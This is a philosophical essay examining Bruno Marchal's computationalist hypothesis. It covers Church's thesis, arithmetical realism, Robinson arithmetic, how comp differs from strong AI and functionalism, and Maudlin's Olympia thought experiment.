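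Constructive mathematics is a good test of this. To assert "A or B", constructive mathematicians require a method for establishing one or the other. They accept one of Marchal's examples, that 4356667654090987890111 is either prime or not, because anyone can check. Its digits add up to 105, so it is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime. They don't accept that every program either stops or runs forever, because there is no general method for deciding which. Yet Andrei Markov, whom Marchal's 2004 paper lists among those who proposed Church's thesis, founded a school of constructive mathematics that rejected unrestricted excluded middle.

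A constructivist can also accept the diagonal argument. One assumes that a machine writes a certain list, derives 0 = 1 and concludes that no machine does so, which is valid without excluded middle. A constructivist can also accept that some programs never stop, since one can write a program whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning. Some constructivists even adopt an axiom, also known as Church's thesis, by which every function on the natural numbers is computable. As they read it, "every program stops or runs forever" would give a computable test for stopping, and no such test exists. Their axiom therefore contradicts sigma-1 realism, but Kleene showed in the 1940s how to interpret it consistently within constructive arithmetic. The axiom is stronger than Marchal's thesis, but it shows that a theory of computation can do without his third clause.

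Marchal's own concept of computability, however, is classical. In the 2004 paper, he considers a function that, for every input, equals 1 if there are infinitely many of those prime pairs and 0 otherwise. He calls it computable even though nobody at the time knew which of two trivial programs computed it, and he admits that this is "platonistic or classical talk". A thesis about functions that are computable in this classical sense does presuppose arithmetical realism. The redundancy remark therefore holds for Marchal's version of Church's thesis but not for the thesis in general, and the three-part definition is clearer because it states the assumption openly.

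Kellett replied to the 2020 message that nothing in it proved arithmetical realism, since one could say all of it while regarding mathematics as convention. Marchal had argued that many theorems about computation hold for every programming language, so they can't depend on the conventions of one. This shows that we don't choose what follows from our conventions. A conventionalist can accept that, since the inventors of chess didn't choose whether its rules let White force a win. The two sides disagree about whether it can be a fact that a program never stops when no accepted axioms prove it, and the diagonal argument doesn't settle this.

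### Does arithmetic run computations or describe them?

Jones had a more serious complaint. In an exchange that Marchal (2006) answers in *Only Existence is necessary?*, he accused Marchal of sliding from "mathematical statements are objectively true" to "mathematical objects exist", and from there to "mathematical objects can have experiences". Kellett argued in 2018 that "exists" has two meanings, one for an integer between 2 and 4 and another for the moon, and that existence in the first sense permits only descriptions of computations. Their objections combine into one argument:

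1. "There is a number between 2 and 4" is true without anybody's help.
2. Its truth does not make the number 3 exist in the way the moon exists.
3. A computation has to run, and only something that exists in the moon's way can run.
4. Arithmetic therefore describes computations but doesn't run them.

The first premise is an instance of arithmetical realism. A platonist might challenge the second with an argument from the logician Gottlob Frege, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Mathematical sentences contain terms meant to refer to objects, many of these sentences are true, and a sentence can't be true unless its terms succeed in referring, so the objects exist. Jones resisted this step. *Yablo, Quine and Carnap on ontology* (1Z, 2009) summarises work by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who holds that we may be speaking metaphorically when we say that numbers exist.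 Jones also complained that platonists need an extra organ to perceive mathematical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* likewise describes the problem of how we could know about abstract objects as the most important argument against platonism.

Marchal doesn't need to win this dispute, because he accepts the second premise. He told Jones that when he says a number exists, he means only that the statement expressing its existence is true. He also denied that numbers have experiences, which he attributes only to persons. In the 2009 thread he allowed readers to interpret arithmetic formalistically, realistically or metaphorically. Elsewhere he says that under computationalism numbers have the basic kind of existence and the moon is only an appearance. But that is a conclusion of his argument, so he can't use it to defend one of the argument's steps.

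That leaves the third premise. Marchal's reply to Kellett compares two theories. The first has axioms only for zero and for s(x), the number after x. According to Marchal, it contains descriptions of all computations but implements none. The second adds arithmetical operations and becomes Turing universal. The archived copy of his message shows axioms for addition alone, which can't be enough: Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement about natural numbers that uses only addition, whereas no procedure can decide which programs stop. The theory that Marchal needs is Robinson arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson set out in *Undecidable Theories* (1953):

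- s(x) ≠ 0
- if s(x) = s(y), then x = y
- x = 0, or x = s(y) for some y
- adding 0 to x gives x
- adding s(y) to x gives s(x + y)
- multiplying x by 0 gives 0
- multiplying x by s(y) gives (x × y) + x

These axioms can serve as rules of calculation. To add 2 and 1, one writes s(s(0)) + s(0), which equals s(s(s(0)) + 0) by the fifth axiom and s(s(s(0))) by the fourth. They can also express what programs do. A run that stops is a finite sequence of states, and Gödel showed how to encode such a sequence in numbers using remainders. With addition and multiplication, one can then write a formula that is true of a number exactly when that number encodes a correct run of a given program. The statement that a program stops can therefore be written as a sigma-1 sentence. Robinson arithmetic proves every true sentence of this kind, so whenever a program stops, there is a proof that it does.

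This answers part of the objection. In the theory without addition and multiplication, nothing distinguishes a number that encodes a correct run of a program from one that encodes an incorrect run. Robinson arithmetic does distinguish them, and it also determines what the program would have done with other inputs, which a record of one run does not.

Kellett can accept all this and still say that no computation has happened. It is timelessly true that a certain number encodes a run, but a proof of this calculates nothing until somebody or something works through it. Jones similarly asked how computations could compete without time in "Platonia", Marchal's name for the realm of arithmetical truth. Marchal answered that by competition he meant a fixed mathematical weighting over all computations. The steps of a run do have an order, and in mathematics running means only that. Marchal adds that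 physicists have only ever defined a physical computation as the physical implementation of a mathematical one. He may well be right, but physicists also use the equation of an ellipse to describe a planet's orbit, and the equation doesn't move the planet.

Robinson arithmetic therefore implements computations in the logician's sense, and if Kellett means that sense, he is wrong to claim that it only describes them. Whether this kind of implementation is enough for experience is a question about minds, which we can't settle from axioms about addition and multiplication. A reader could accept all three clauses of comp and still resist Marchal's conclusion at the eighth step, where he needs a separate argument that experience does not depend on physical activity.

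## How the hypothesis differs from strong AI and functionalism

Someone who accepts all three clauses of comp might also call themselves a functionalist, or a believer in strong AI. Marchal distinguishes comp from both. In *Re*, a mailing-list message of August 2005 to Lee Corbin, he ranked three claims about machines, given here from weakest to strongest:

- Behavioural mechanism: a robot or program can behave as if it were conscious.
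- The strong AI thesis: a robot or program can be conscious.
- Comp: the "yes doctor" clause, Church's thesis and arithmetical realism.

Comp implies strong AI. If a doctor replaced your brain with a computer at the right level, then by the "yes doctor" clause you would wake up and notice no difference, so a machine running a program would be conscious. The converse fails because machines might be conscious even if we are not machines. If human experience depended on uncomputable events in our neurons, no program could replace a human brain, but engineers might still build a robot of a completely different design that felt pain. Even someone who believes that the computer in your skull would be conscious can deny that it would be you. Comp also assumes arithmetical realism, which is not part of strong AI.

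The step from strong AI to behavioural mechanism is less secure, because strong AI requires only that some program be conscious, and that program might have a dim sensation and no way to act on it. The implication holds if "conscious" means conscious roughly as we are, with the behaviour that normally goes with it. Comp implies behavioural mechanism more directly, since a patient with a correct replacement would keep talking and acting as before. The converse fails here too if a machine could do all of that and feel nothing.

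The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict Marchal's ordering only because it uses the word "computationalism" differently. It defines strong AI as the claim that some artificial computation is thought, and computationalism as the claim that all thought is computation, and it calls the two logically independent. One could hold that all thought is computation but that only living cells perform the kind that amounts to thinking. Someone with this view is a computationalist who rejects strong AI, but she would also refuse the doctor's computer, so she doesn't accept comp. Comp implies strong AI because its definition includes an artificial device. It doesn't imply the encyclopedia's computationalism, because it concerns "my parts" and leaves open whether an angel could think without computing.

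### Varieties of functionalism

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For them, pain is the state that tends to result from tissue damage and to cause groaning, complaint and avoidance, whether neurons or chips play that role. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this view bare functionalism and distinguishes it from two stronger ones. Computational functionalists add that the right computational structure is enough for consciousness, and digital computational functionalists add further that the computation is digital.

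A bare functionalist can reject both additions. She may hold that nothing is in pain unless it tends to produce actual screams, just as a computer model of an oven can't cook a turkey. She may also think that some of the causal relations inside a brain matter without being computational. Even a computational functionalist can refuse a digital brain. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that the relevant computation might have to be analogue. They also describe the reverse position, that computational structure doesn't determine consciousness but a digital machine could still be conscious if its hardware met certain further conditions.

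Comp is closest to digital computational functionalism, but its "yes doctor" clause concerns what would happen after an operation, not what mental states are. A dualist could accept the clause by holding that a law of nature attaches experience to every system with the right organisation. Campero and colleagues attribute this possibility to Chalmers.

A bare functionalist who insists on real behaviour, such as real screams, could accept a digital brain that controls a real body. She might object, however, to the sixth step of Marchal's argument, which moves both the patient and the surroundings into a computer. Marchal writes there that a machine can emulate the interface between person and environment "by definition of comp". He apparently intends his definition to include more than a bare functionalist has to grant.

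### Naming a level

Functionalists also disagree about how much of the brain's organisation matters. Pelczar illustrates this in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* with a lookup table like Aaronson's, an enormous Excel workbook that controls a living body in place of its brain. By stipulation, the body behaves exactly as before. The example is a version of the philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead thought experiment.

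According to what Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, this system has no mind, because the relevant organisation is detailed processing by neurons throughout the brain. Input-output functionalism implies that the workbook has a mind just like yours, because only the relation between the brain's inputs and outputs matters.

In the earlier notation for the substitution level, these functionalists assert S(n) for different values of n. If the replacement is digital, each assertion implies ∃n S(n), but ∃n S(n) doesn't imply any of them. This is why Marchal told Corbin that comp is weaker than all the precise functionalist theses in the literature. In 2014 he recalled that his old definition of comp had been "En (functionalism is true at level n)", where E means "there exists". Strictly, the comparison applies only to the first clause, since a functionalist need not be a realist about arithmetic.

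Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that functionalism needs to specify a level of organisation. Without one it becomes "nearly vacuous", because the brain's chemistry and physical structure also count as organisation. If everything about the mind depends on the physical, then copying the organisation at every level would be enough to reproduce the mind. Comp also leaves the level open, but it avoids most of this objection because it requires the emulation to be digital, and physicalism doesn't guarantee that a digital machine can emulate what the brain does.

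In the message to Corbin, Marchal also made a much bolder claim: functionalism implies comp, comp makes functionalism false, and functionalism is therefore inconsistent. Taken literally, this would refute even a functionalist who had named the right level. Yet he says later in the same message that a functionalist who bets on the right level can be correct. The argument makes sense if one separates two claims:

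- L: a digital replacement at the level of neurons preserves experience.
- K: we know that L is true.

K implies L, because nobody can know something false. L implies comp, if we grant Church's thesis and arithmetical realism. If Marchal is right, comp implies that nobody can know the level, which contradicts K. K therefore implies its own falsehood, but the argument doesn't refute L. "Functionalism" in the 2005 argument has to mean K. "Know" has to mean something close to "prove", because Marchal's reasons for calling the level unknowable don't rule out good evidence for it.

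Functionalists don't seem to claim to know the substitution level. Pelczar lists Schwitzgebel and Chalmers among the mainstream functionalists, who do name a level. But Schwitzgebel writes that functionalists tend not to commit to specifics, and says only that a robot with rough equivalents of our most important cognitive functions is "probably close enough". Chalmers ends *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* by recommending a "minimal computationalism" compatible with many different views. Marchal's complaint that functionalists ignore their own uncertainty about the level is more justified. They can ignore it because their theories of mind don't depend on it, whereas he says that his derivation of physics has to take it into account explicitly.

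### An exchange about analogue brains

In March 2014 another member of the mailing list, Stathis Papaioannou, proposed a definition of functionalism that doesn't mention computers. If you reproduce the brain's observable behaviour, meaning all its outputs for all possible inputs, you also reproduce the mind. If the replacement is a digital computer, this amounts to computationalism. But suppose the brain's operation depends on exact real numbers, so that every digital approximation fails. An analogue device might still work, in which case the patient would survive, functionalism would be true and comp would be false.

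Marchal thought this kind of functionalism was trivially true because anything could count as a function. If the brain's function were to link a divine soul to a body, for example, a doctor who preserved all the brain's functions would also preserve that link, and no patient would have a reason to refuse. Papaioannou answered that he meant only observable behaviour. This made his claim non-trivial, because the behaviour might continue without the consciousness. Marchal suggested calling this view "mechanism" and keeping "functionalism" for Hilary Putnam's version, which he described as computationalism with "a fuzzy fixed level".

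Papaioannou has the better case on terminology, because Schwitzgebel's bare functionalism allows for analogue devices, so only digital versions of functionalism imply the first clause of comp. But Papaioannou's own definition has a problem, because if only inputs and outputs matter, the Excel workbook has a mind. He supported the definition by quoting an encyclopedia entry that compares mental states to mousetraps, which people can make from almost anything, and contrasts them with diamonds, which have to be carbon. According to the same entry, however, functionalists usually distinguish internal states more finely than behaviour alone would allow.

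Papaioannou also listed four possible results of replacing a brain, and Marchal gave a verdict on each:

| Behaviour reproduced | Consciousness reproduced | Marchal's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Behavioural mechanism is false |
| Yes | No | Comp is false |
| Yes | Yes | Comp is true, unless the consciousness is an impostor's |
| No | Yes | A "bad" substitution |

A single failed operation wouldn't justify the first two verdicts, because the doctor might have used too coarse a copy. Failure counts against comp only if it occurs at every substitution level. Even then, behavioural mechanism could be true, since a robot of another design might behave as if it were conscious. A single success would make the first clause true, even if nobody could confirm it. The impostor in the third row wakes up conscious and has your memories but isn't you, so strong AI is true even though you haven't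 survived.

### The name, and a hypothesis that nobody had stated

Corbin complained in 2005 that Marchal used the name "comp" indiscriminately, blurring an old doctrine with a set of theories that went much further. Corbin understood computationalism as the familiar doctrine that robots running classical programs can be conscious, which he considered basically the same as functionalism. He had argued for it in high school in 1965, and people interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, had been discussing uploading for more than twenty-five years.

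Marchal replied that the doctrine about robots already had a clear name, the strong AI thesis. He agreed that the "yes doctor" clause was no more than uploading. He also corrected Corbin's description of him as trying to derive comp from computationalism, since he instead derives physics from comp.

This reply addresses the more important part of the worry by separating the premise from the conclusion. The name is still a problem, because the 2004 definition gives "Classical Computationalism" as a synonym for comp. A reader who already identifies as a computationalist could accept claims about their own survival and about arithmetic without noticing. In 2014 Marchal warned Papaioannou that a non-standard use of "functionalism" could cause confusion. Corbin had given Marchal much the same warning about "comp".

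In Pour la Science, Delahaye argued that the universal dovetailer would run every possible mind. He found this hard to believe, so he looked for an unstated hypothesis in the argument and concluded that it depended on functionalism. A program that calculates prime numbers can run on all sorts of machines, and he had assumed that the same is true of a mind. Without that assumption, one could accept that a program captures everything the brain does and still insist that only brain tissue can feel. Digital mechanism alone doesn't exclude this position, which Delahaye compares to vitalism, the old belief that life requires something beyond ordinary chemistry.

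The 2004 "yes doctor" clause includes this assumption. How much functionalism it includes depends on whether it covers every correct substitution at the right level or only some. If a brain made of silicon neurons would preserve your experience but a clockwork computer running the same program would not, you could accept the first substitution and refuse the second. Marchal needs the clause to cover every correct substitution, because his argument lets the machine vary freely. Standish suggests that the dovetailer could even run on pebbles that an infinitely patient child moves around a grid. The 2004 wording also fits this broader reading better, since it requires only that the substitution be digital and functionally correct.

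### Does a mind need a physical device?

Most functionalists would say that the child and the pebbles must at least exist. They assume physical supervenience, the idea that experience cannot differ without a physical difference. Maudlin uses a more specific version, in which your experience at a given time depends entirely on the physical activity in your brain at that time, so an inert object with no causal connection to you can neither give you a toothache nor cure one. He argues that this conflicts with computationalism, which he defines as the view that running the right program is sufficient for a given experience and that carrying out some nontrivial computation is necessary for it.

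Maudlin imagines Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose that Klara has a toothache whenever it runs a certain program from a certain starting arrangement. Maudlin then designs a second machine, Olympia, with the troughs placed in the order in which Klara would visit them. If Klara would visit a trough twice, Olympia has duplicates of it connected by pipes. A mechanical arm moves along the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara would have done, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Olympia therefore performs only trivial computation, and a computationalist must conclude that it has no toothache.

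Maudlin next connects a jammed copy of Klara to every trough. If the water level in any trough differed from the expected one, a float would pull a chain and release the copy, which would take over from the arm. Olympia would now respond correctly to any starting arrangement, so it runs the program and ought to have the toothache. But when the levels are as expected, the floats and copies never move, so the physical activity is the same as it was without the copies. The same activity is thus accompanied by a toothache only when the copies are connected. The toothache would even stop if the chains rusted so badly that they would break if pulled, although nothing ever pulls them.

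Marchal had published a related argument in 1988. He imagines filming a network of artificial neurons, cutting some of the connections and projecting the film onto the network, so that the neurons fire as if they were still connected. In a note to the 2004 paper, Marchal says that Maudlin tried to modify comp to keep materialism, while he himself started from comp and was led to modify materialism.

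Standish reports Colin Klein's objection to the argument, which is that Olympia is given the results of a computation in advance and so isn't the sort of machine on which consciousness might depend. Standish himself considers another way to resist it, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the jammed copies do run in other universes. He thinks a multiverse this rich would still lead to Marchal's conclusion, because it would contain all possible human experiences, as the dovetailer does.

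A computationalist could also accept that idle parts matter to consciousness. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, already counts inactive elements. Maudlin finds this hard to believe. If you remove pins that the ball never touches from a pinball table, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, and he can't see how an untouched piece of metal could determine whether Olympia is in pain. This implausibility counts against the view, but the chains and the jammed gears are physical objects, so someone who accepts it can still say that experience depends entirely on physical things. The argument shows a conflict between computationalism and the thesis that experience depends on physical *activity*, which is narrower than materialism.

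The definition of comp leaves open whether a mind needs matter. The doctor installs a physical device, and none of the clauses mentions a mind without one.

The definition is less neutral about which devices would work. Maudlin allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain may be conscious, since pulses of electricity or water would pass between its parts much as signals pass between neurons. Someone who agrees with him could say yes to a doctor who offers digital neurons wired like the originals and no to one who offers Olympia. If the "yes doctor" clause requires only that *some* digital device would work, she can accept it and remain a materialist. If it covers every device that emulates her brain correctly, accepting it would commit her to accepting Olympia too, so she would reject it before Marchal's argument began.
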